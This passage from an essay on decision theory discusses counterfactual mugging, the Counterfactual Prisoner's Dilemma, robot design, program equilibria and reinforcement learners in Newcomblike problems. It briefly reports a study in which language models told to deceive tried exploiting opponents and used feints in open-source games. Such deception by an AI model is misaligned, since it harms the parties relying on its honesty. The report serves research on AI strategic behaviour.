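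Stastny describes a similar "meta-commitment" more exactly. The agent promises to act as it would have liked to commit itself, had it known about the problem when it made the promise. What the promise covers then depends on what the agent's original theory would have endorsed at that moment. Applied to counterfactual mugging, this gives different answers for CDT and EDT agents:

| When the agent makes the commitment | Originally a CDT agent | Originally an EDT agent |
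|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | Pays | Pays |
| After the toss and any prediction, but before hearing the result | Refuses | Pays |
| After hearing "heads" | Refuses | Refuses |

The middle row covers games that Omega set up before the agent made its commitment. A CDT agent thinks it is too late to influence any prediction, so a promise to pay could only cost it money. An EDT agent doesn't yet know how the coin landed and takes its own promise as evidence that Omega predicted it. This fits Leong's suggestion that someone might still have time to commit to a game set up before she was born, as long as she hasn't yet heard about it.

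In reply to the middle row, the 2026 proposal suggests that nobody has been predicting people closely enough, before they made the commitment, for the exception to matter. That is probably true of human beings. But this reply concedes that the commitment doesn't cover every old game, and Omega could be an exception.

The commitment could instead cover whatever would have been good to promise at any earlier date, including dates before the agent existed. It would then apply to all three rows, but the agent would need a reason to adopt it other than the expected benefits of doing so. And no version of the commitment covers Leong's agent, which had made no commitment when Omega arrived. The proposal's author prefers a different defence of these theories, and suspects that this one fails because nobody can avoid the metaphysical questions it tries to set aside.

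### The Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma

Shortly after posing his question, Leong found an argument that convinced him. Another forum writer, Cousin_it, had come up with the same idea independently. In their Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands. On heads, it then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. On tails, it pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. With a perfect predictor, the four policies earn these amounts:

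| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Refuse on both | $0 | $0 |

An agent that has seen heads can reason just as it did in counterfactual mugging. Its answer on heads affects only what Omega would have paid on tails, and the coin didn't land tails, so the agent keeps its $100. It would have reasoned the same way on tails. Omega foresees this and pays nothing, so the agent ends with $0 when it could have had $9,900.

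The table has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, with the agent on heads and the agent on tails as the two players. Whatever the other does, each gains $100 by refusing, yet both do better if both pay than if both refuse. But only one of them ever exists, so they can't bargain or punish each other. A commenter on Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) describes updatelessness in similar terms, as a way to learn things without losing coordination with one's counterfactual selves.

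This result is harder to dismiss than the average payoff in counterfactual mugging. In this game, which Demski calls all-upside, the agent that refuses does worse in the real world whichever way the coin landed, even if it cares only about real money.

Leong used it against a principle that many people find natural. The principle is that an agent should hold any fact it knows about the world fixed in every alternative it considers, and ignore what it would have done had the fact been otherwise. An agent that follows this principle and knows the coin landed heads would never consider what it would have done on tails, even though its $10,000 depends on that.

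He concluded that we should evaluate policies instead of single acts, but the table shows that this isn't enough. Suppose the agent sees heads and then picks the best policy for a world in which the coin landed heads. It will pick "pay on tails only", which earns $10,000, and keep its $100. On tails it would have picked "pay on heads only" and kept its money too. Omega predicts both refusals, so the agent gets nothing. To earn $9,900, an agent that chooses among policies has to choose as though it hadn't yet seen the coin.

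Leong later published a version with a threat, *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*. Omega tosses a coin, predicts what the agent would choose if the coin had landed the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope. It then explains everything, including the result of the toss, and asks for $1. If Omega predicted that the agent would have refused, it does $1 million worth of damage to the agent. An agent that always pays loses $1, and one that always refuses loses $1 million.

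One reader still objected that the other result of the toss never happened, so the self that refuses there doesn't exist and can't get anyone punished. Someone replied that the prediction in the envelope is a fact about the real world. The reader had just said he would refuse on either side, so Omega would have predicted this correctly and carried out the threat. This reply seems right, because Omega's prediction is about the agent's disposition to answer in a certain way, and that disposition is real even if the other self doesn't exist.

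Another reader pointed out that the new version turns a bribe into extortion, and that an agent might have good reason to pay when offered a bribe but refuse when threatened, to avoid encouraging more threats. Leong accepted the point and asked readers to assume that refusing wouldn't discourage further threats. The original game avoids this complication.

The argument also works when the other result was never possible. In a version that uses a digit of π, Omega tells the agent whether the digit is odd or even, asks for $100, and pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid on hearing the opposite. Omega only has to work out what the agent's program returns when given the false report, so it doesn't have to describe a world in which π has a different digit. As before, agents that always pay end with $9,900.

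### The case with only one side

A commenter agreed that the agent should pay in Leong's game but denied that this has any bearing on counterfactual mugging. The agent's answers on heads and tails are closely linked, because the result of the toss gives it no reason to answer differently. The commenter compared this to twins playing a prisoner's dilemma in rooms with differently coloured walls. Paying on heads makes it very likely that the agent would also have paid on tails, and so that it will really receive $10,000. The agent is acting for its own benefit, as in Newcomb's problem, and doesn't have to care about its other self. In counterfactual mugging, only the other self could benefit.

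We can see how strong the link has to be. Let r be the probability that the agent would give the same answer on the other side of the coin. An EDT agent that has seen heads compares:

Pay: r × $10,000 − $100

Refuse: (1 − r) × $10,000

For an EDT agent, the game is another Newcomb's problem. The agent pays if the predictor's accuracy, r, is above 50.5%. So an agent can update on the coin, reject UDT and still earn $9,900, as long as it treats its own choice as evidence about the prediction. A CDT agent treats the prediction as fixed, so it refuses to pay and earns nothing.

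Leong conceded that the link lets the agent justify paying without evaluating policies. To break the link, he suggested that Omega ask for $200 on tails instead of $100, so that the agent could pay on heads without being bound to pay on tails. This helps only a little, because the extra $100 is small compared with the $10,000 prize. An agent that pays whenever the prize is much larger than the price will still pay on both sides, and the break-even value of r on tails rises only from 50.5% to 51%.

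An agent can therefore consistently pay in the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma and refuse in counterfactual mugging, and Leong accepted this too. He maintained that his game still removes the main objection to paying, because what the agent would have done in a branch that didn't happen isn't always irrelevant. Someone who refuses in counterfactual mugging needs a narrower claim, such as that these facts matter only when they affect what she really gets. Leong thought it unprincipled to make an exception for games that resemble a prisoner's dilemma. But the narrower rule has a clear rationale for anyone who cares only about real outcomes, and it doesn't look ad hoc.

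Evaluating policies won't settle the one-sided case, counterfactual mugging, either. In Leong's game, always paying beats always refusing whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the comparison between those two policies doesn't depend on the probabilities. In counterfactual mugging, the paying policy does better on tails and worse on heads, so the comparison depends on how the two results are weighted. Once the agent knows that the coin landed heads, refusing does better unless the agent keeps using its earlier probabilities.

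Scott Garrabrant designed a poker game that raises the same problem without an Omega who seems to be playing a trick. Player A draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it. Player B, who can predict A's policy perfectly but can't see a hidden card, then states the probability p that it is high, and A loses p² dollars. If A never shows the card, B always says 50% and A loses 25 cents. If A shows only low cards, she loses nothing on those, but B recognises every hidden card as high and she loses a dollar, for an average of 50 cents. (The wiki entry *Counterfactual Mugging* says that always showing the card would do better on average, but that also costs 50 cents.)

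A player holding a low card can save 25 cents by showing it. If she hides it, only the version of her that drew a high card benefits, and she knows she isn't that version. Over many hands she should hide it, because she will also draw plenty of high cards. In a single hand she never expected to play, she faces the same question as Leong's agent, though hiding a low card seems much less strange than handing $100 to Omega.

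### If CDT recommends its rival

Another objection to relying on the imagined choice concerns Casper's claim that CDT would select FDT. If CDT recommends another theory, it seems to defeat itself, so it is unclear why anyone should follow its recommendation. A commenter on Casper's post, apparently Leong, raised this objection, and Casper replied that he didn't especially care.

The commenter's fuller answer was that everyone begins a philosophical argument with beliefs and intuitions about what would happen if they acted differently. They find that some of these conflict and revise them until the conflicts are gone, a result philosophers call reflective equilibrium. On this account, CDT's recommendation can be useful even if CDT isn't true. A causal decision theorist discovers that her theory doesn't recommend itself and that FDT does, at least when predictors respond only to choices. She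 then moves to FDT because it is more coherent.

This avoids Kagan's objection to Gauthier that a theory's advice to believe its rival is worthless if the theory is false. The convert notices a tension among her existing beliefs and removes it, without citing CDT as an authority. The imagined choice then serves only to reveal the conflict, not as an instruction to anyone.

But she can remove the tension in more than one way. Her starting beliefs might include these:

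- An act is rational if it has the best expected effects.
- The correct theory of rational acts recommends that agents follow it.
- A CDT agent would install different code in itself if it could.

If the last belief is true, at least one of the others must be false. A convert to FDT rejects the first, while MacAskill would reject the second because he thinks a rational disposition can lead to irrational acts. His beliefs would then be just as consistent as the convert's. The commenter acknowledged that people could resolve the inconsistencies in a different order or hold different assumptions fixed, and claimed only that the move to FDT was plausibly correct.

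Someone who insists that a theory should recommend itself need not accept FDT, because a CDT agent that is free to rewrite itself installs Son-of-CDT instead. To arrive at FDT, she must also decide that predictions made before the rewrite should count. To pay Omega after heads, she must decide that the probabilities she had before the toss should count as well. She may find both changes attractive because they make her principles simpler and more uniform, but someone more firmly convinced that a lost coin toss is over can reach an equilibrium in which she keeps her $100.

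## Where someone does choose the code: designing robots

The outside chooser is imaginary, but engineers do write a robot's code before it acts. Some defenders of the best-program argument therefore ask what code an engineer should write. Leong quotes cousin_it, who recommends thinking about which decision theory we would want to program into an AI that others might copy or inspect. Cousin_it says this handles the basic puzzles, such as Newcomb's problem, and we can then see which intuitions carry over to people.

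This version avoids the objection that nobody chose the code. The engineer also has an ordinary motive, since she is richer if her robot brings home $1,000,000 than if it brings home $1,000. It is unclear how much of her reasoning applies to anyone else.

### Why a designer needs a theory

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* argues that programmers must understand how an AI decides, because tests can't cover every situation it will meet. It cites an experiment by Bird and Layzell with a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates evolution. In a simulation, the search would have produced an oscillating circuit, but on real hardware it turned the circuit tracks on its motherboard into a crude radio that picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers. Letting the AI choose its own decision theory doesn't help either, since a CDT agent would turn itself into Son-of-CDT and still be vulnerable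 to Retro Blackmail.

EDT is also vulnerable to blackmail. An AI investor thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher knows whether the scandal is real and can predict the AI perfectly. He sends the AI a message asking for $100 million if and only if exactly one of two things is true: there is a scandal, or the AI will pay. The message explains this rule. An EDT agent that gets the message reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, while if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays, although paying does nothing to prevent a scandal.

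| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that pays | Gets the message, loses $100 million | No message, loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Program that refuses | No message, loses nothing | Gets the message, loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

Even an engineer who follows EDT will pick the program that refuses if she chooses before any message arrives, because her choice of program is not evidence about the scandal. So designers who follow either CDT or EDT have reasons to install something other than their own theory.

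The right program also depends on how much the designer controls. A designer who writes one program for both players in a prisoner's dilemma should make it cooperate. If she can alter only one of two copies after they are made, Soares and Fallenstein agree with CDT that she should make that one defect, since her change won't affect what the other does. CDT and FDT disagree about which of these two designers a robot resembles when it is already facing its copy.

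### From robots to agents nobody designed

A commenter on Casper's post, apparently Leong, suggested that talk of an outside chooser is really an analogy with robots. The commenter admitted that the idea wasn't yet precise. It can be set out like this:

1. A designer who must prepare a robot for many situations should give it the program that does best across them.
2. A robot's program is therefore good if it matches what such a designer would choose.
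3. The same test applies to an agent that nobody designed.
4. Such an agent should therefore do what a program that passes the test would do.

Line 1 is hard to deny once someone has listed the situations and said how likely each one is. Line 2 already depends less on a real designer, because a robot could pass the test through a lucky typing error. That seems harmless, since we can judge a robot's code by how well it works.

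Line 3 is the main step that needs a defence, though line 4 also assumes that the merit of a design carries over to the acts it produces. In line 1, the designer has a reason to prefer one program because the predictor will read the code she writes and fill the box accordingly. When nobody writes the code, writing has no such effect, and we are left with only a way of grading programs.

One forum writer who favours the newer theories defended a step like this by comparing people with calculators. The rules of arithmetic are the same for both, so moving a decision from a brain to a chip shouldn't change whether it is correct. That is plausible, but it doesn't tell us which standard of correctness to use. A causal decision theorist can agree and apply her own standard to both people and robots. Like MacAskill, she can approve of building a robot that pays the driver and still call the payment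 a mistake.

Another defence from the commenter who proposed the analogy is that someone inside the universe really does decide to reason with the model of an outside chooser. This gives a theorist a reason to want the theory outside the game to match the one inside it, but the defence doesn't apply to an agent that never made such a decision.

### How far the analogy holds

Unlike an outside chooser, a real designer has a past. A predictor may have studied her before she wrote anything, and Leong pointed out that a counterfactual mugging could be set up before anyone had built the AI. As Demski noted, a designer who already knew that the coin had landed heads would build a robot that refuses, so the analogy supports paying only if she didn't know the result. We could appeal to an earlier designer who knew less, but she would be imaginary, just like the outside chooser.

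A designer's aims may also differ from the robot's. Suppose a firm sends out 1,000 robots programmed to pay, and each meets Omega with a separate fair coin. About 500 of them lose $100 and about 500 gain $10,000, so the firm makes roughly $4.95 million. The firm doesn't have to care about unreal worlds, because its other robots really do get tails. A robot that has seen heads and cares only about its own money can't share the firm's reason for paying.

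The gap is wider when the two sides are opponents. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an AI in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who can predict its move with 90% accuracy. Suppose they cooperate if they expect it to cooperate and otherwise defect. With the payoffs used earlier for Ana and Ben's robots, the AI's expected scores are:

Cooperate: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8

Defect: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2

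The robot does better with code that cooperates. But its programmers would do best with a robot that cooperates whatever they do, since they could then defect and score 3 while the robot got 0. The program they would choose is therefore good for the robot only if they share its goals.

Even a cooperative robot can involve two decision theories. Oesterheld (2019) studied an agent that tries to get the highest score from an overseer, who scores each act by its expected utility. The agent uses one theory to seek a high score, and the overseer uses another to calculate the score. The situation determines which theory describes the agent's behaviour.

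Designers also prepare for some situations and neglect others. When the predictor is 99% accurate, one-boxing code earns $979,000 more on average than two-boxing code. If it costs $10 more to write, it is worth writing only if the robot's chance of meeting such a predictor is above 1 in 97,900. The designer of a robot that delivers letters may reasonably save the $10. If her robot then meets Omega, the program she had reason to write will take both boxes, even though a program written for "many situations" would take one. Anyone who still wants the robot to take one box is relying on an imagined designer's reasons rather than the real designer's.

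Finally, people can't install code in themselves. Leong thought that if we could bind ourselves perfectly, our commitments would amount to the same thing as an AI rewriting itself, and that the argument is somewhat harder to make without this ability. Habits can do part of the work, as Casper suggested. Suppose a habit of keeping promises makes the stranded hitchhiker pay with probability h, and the driver rescues her with that same probability. Her expected loss is

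h² × $1,000 + (1 − h) × $1,000,000

Without such a habit, she loses her life, which she values at $1,000,000. A habit that works 80% of the time reduces her expected loss to $200,640, and a perfect one reduces it to $1,000. She therefore has a good reason to cultivate the habit before she travels, but if she never forms it, it can't give her that reason in town.

### Agreement about what to build

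Many people on both sides think the design question is the easy one. In *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano says he hopes nobody thinks we should make an AI that uses CDT. He says causal decision theorists wouldn't recommend it, because the consequences would be bad. He thinks everyone more or less agrees that the theory an AI uses should be "more in the updateless regime". In his view, the remaining disagreement is about which questions are interesting and how to use words like "right".

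A forum participant sympathetic to CDT confirmed part of this. The participant didn't want AI systems that always follow CDT and knew of nobody else in the CDT camp who did, though the sample was small. On this account, academic philosophers ask what makes a decision rational, while AI safety researchers ask what algorithm it would be rational to build.

Another participant, who worked at MIRI, objected that a CDT designer asked to program an AI would install Son-of-CDT, which, unlike UDT, still two-boxes if the prediction was made before the code was written. The participant who favoured CDT came to a similar view, that all the theories recommend building robots that one-box and twins that cooperate with each other, but that the theories may differ in other cases.

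Christiano is therefore right about the central cases but overstates the agreement if "updateless" means UDT. The agreement is also a problem for anyone who uses robots to defend one-boxing. If a causal decision theorist already accepts everything about the robot and still takes both boxes herself, describing the robot again gives her no reason to change her mind.

The forum writer who compared people with calculators denied that the two questions can be kept separate. If someone learned to copy human minds into computers, supporters of CDT could face a prisoner's dilemma with their own copies. Their theory would require them to defect, so the dispute would have practical consequences for people as well as robots.

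### When submitting a program is the move

In some games, the players submit programs. The idea goes back at least to Howard (1988) and to Peter Danielson, who wrote *Artificial Morality* (1992). Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, credits both with discussing conditional moves in the prisoner's dilemma, such as cooperating if the other player will. A later paper with the same title, *Program equilibrium*, describes Howard's BASIC program, which prints "Same Program" when it receives an identical program and "Different Program" otherwise.

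Tennenholtz builds on the fact that a computer can treat a program both as instructions to run and as a file to read. Each player submits a program, and each program can read the other before it picks a move. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player can do better by replacing her own while the others stay the same. His program for the prisoner's dilemma is short:

```
if my_program == other_program:    # compares the two texts
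    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

With the same payoffs as before, a player who submits the program on the left earns these amounts against each opponent:

| | Against the exact-copy program | Against a program that always cooperates | Against a program that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-copy program | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Always cooperates | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Always defects | 1 | 3 | 1 |

If both players submit the exact-copy program, they each get 2. A player who switches to any other text makes her opponent's program defect, so she can't get more than 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the game is played only once. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, so letting programs read each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

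Tennenholtz extended the method to any finite game. Each player submits a program whose text contains an agreed plan for everyone and a punishment for each player. If all the texts match, each program carries out its part of the plan. If player i's text differs, the others play the strategies that make i's best possible payoff as low as possible. Tennenholtz calls this payoff i's threat point. A set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when some combination of independent strategies produces it and every player gets at least her threat point. Economists call results of this type folk theorems.

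In the prisoner's dilemma, the threat point is 1, which allows unfair plans. Suppose the agreed text makes player 1 always cooperate and player 2 cooperate half the time. Player 1 then averages ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1, and player 2 averages ½ × 2 + ½ × 3 = 2.5. Player 1 gains nothing by submitting a different program, so this is an equilibrium too.

These results support the best-program argument less than they may seem to. Its second premise requires a program that scores best, but here which program scores best depends on what the opponent submits. A player facing the exact-copy program should submit the same text, while a player facing an unconditional cooperator should submit a program that defects. CDT can also explain the cooperation, as it could when Ana and Ben's robots read each other's code. And copying the winner's act can go badly. Two exact-copy programs cooperate with each other,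 but someone who concludes that she should simply cooperate will get 0 against either of them.

### Programs that run each other

The exact-copy program is also fragile. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that if someone from another community writes a slightly different version, the two versions will defect against each other. The proof-based cooperator described on Arbital avoids this problem, but it may fail to find a proof about something as opaque as a large neural network.

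They favour programs that simulate their opponents. One such program, from earlier work by Oesterheld, cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and cooperates only if the simulated opponent does. When two of these programs meet, each may simulate the other simulating it, and so on, but sooner or later one of them cooperates outright. The program that was simulating it then cooperates too, and so does every program further up the chain of simulations. With ε at 5%, the chain is 20 programs long on average.

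We can check that this gives the opponent a reason to cooperate. If the opponent cooperates with probability q every time it runs, the simulating program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. With the payoffs above, the opponent's expected score is

1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q

This rises with q as long as ε is below one half. With ε at 5%, an opponent that always defects gets 1.1 and one that always cooperates gets 2. How the opponent's code is worded makes no difference, so an agent whose code is already fixed could earn the reward by behaving like the winner.

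With three players, the simulations may never end if ε is below one half. Each program simulates the two others with probability 1 − ε, so each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, which is then more than one. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs a shared list of random numbers, which fixes how many levels of simulation there will be. Each program passes a shortened list to the programs it simulates, so they have fewer levels left and eventually stop. These programs can then reach any achievable payoffs that give every player more than her threat point. Cooper and colleagues also prove that without shared random numbers, no simulation-based programs of the kind they consider can reach all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem, but they leave open exactly which payoffs such programs can reach.

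Language models can now play such games by writing the programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models could read strategic code. They collected 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked the models whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, answered correctly for about 88% of the programs when they had uninformative names, and about 84% when the researchers had scrambled every identifier.

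They then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs against each other over ten rounds of revision. Before each revision, a model could read the code its opponent had last submitted. The researchers told some models just to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive models tried to exploit their opponents more often, and only they used feints, but they didn't do much better than their opponents. Here the model is a real designer inside the world, revising a program that will play on its behalf.

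### What training selects

Designers of modern AI systems seldom write a system's decision rule line by line. They choose a training process, which adjusts the system until it scores well. The resulting program may differ from the one they would have written.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied this for a common kind of learner. It keeps an estimate of how much reward each act brings, updates the estimates from experience, and increasingly picks the act with the highest one. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the learner's probability p of one-boxing and fills the box with that probability. A full box is worth 10 and the visible prize is worth 5, so the expected rewards are:

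One-boxing: 10p

Two-boxing: 10p + 5

The whole policy: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

Whatever p is, the learner finds that two-boxing gives 5 more reward than one-boxing, so it two-boxes more often. This lowers p, which lowers its average reward. The best policy is to always one-box, which gives a reward of 10, but if the learner settles on any policy, it settles on always two-boxing, which gives 5.

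Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose such a learner keeps exploring, its estimates become accurate, and its policy settles. Then every act the policy takes must be the best one available given that policy. Philosophers call such a policy ratifiable. If the learner stops exploring, the guarantee is weaker, and it can get stuck on one-boxing because it no longer finds out what two-boxing would pay. In some games the policy never settles. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to pick each city half the time, and a learner that nearly always takes the act with the highest estimate can't do that.

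The authors think self-driving cars already face problems of this kind. Suppose a manufacturer runs an experiment in which a car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers can't tell which it has chosen. The experiment may show that careful driving is better. But once many self-driving cars drive carefully and people know it, other drivers may cut in front of them more. The experiment tests each style under drivers' present expectations, while the manufacturer needs to know how people will behave once they expect the style she picks.

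Another kind of learner can move towards cooperation. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) replaces each player's program with a number. A player's probability of cooperating rises with her own number and, to a degree γ, with her opponent's. Each player repeatedly adjusts her number in the direction that raises her own payoff. With the payoffs used here, a small increase in her number lowers her payoff by 1 unit through her own extra cooperation and raises it by 2γ units through her opponent's. Starting from even odds of cooperating, selfish learning therefore leads towards cooperation if γ is above one half and towards defection if it is below.

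The first kind of learner compares acts while the predictor's expectations stay fixed, much as a CDT player does at the boxes. The second adjusts the number its opponent reads, so it takes the opponent's response into account, much as a CDT designer does when she writes code. Bell and colleagues also cite earlier work in which learners that assign values directly to policies end up with the policy that has the highest evidential expected utility.

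A designer who wants a one-boxing robot therefore has to choose her training method carefully, and even a suitable method may fail. When Todorov and colleagues also let the players learn how strongly to respond to each other, those that began with a strong response reached high payoffs, but those that began with none didn't reliably learn to cooperate. This also weakens line 3 of the analogy. An agent shaped by trial and error may have exactly the code that its history rewarded and still take both boxes, even though any designer preparing it for Newcomb's problem would have wanted it to take one.
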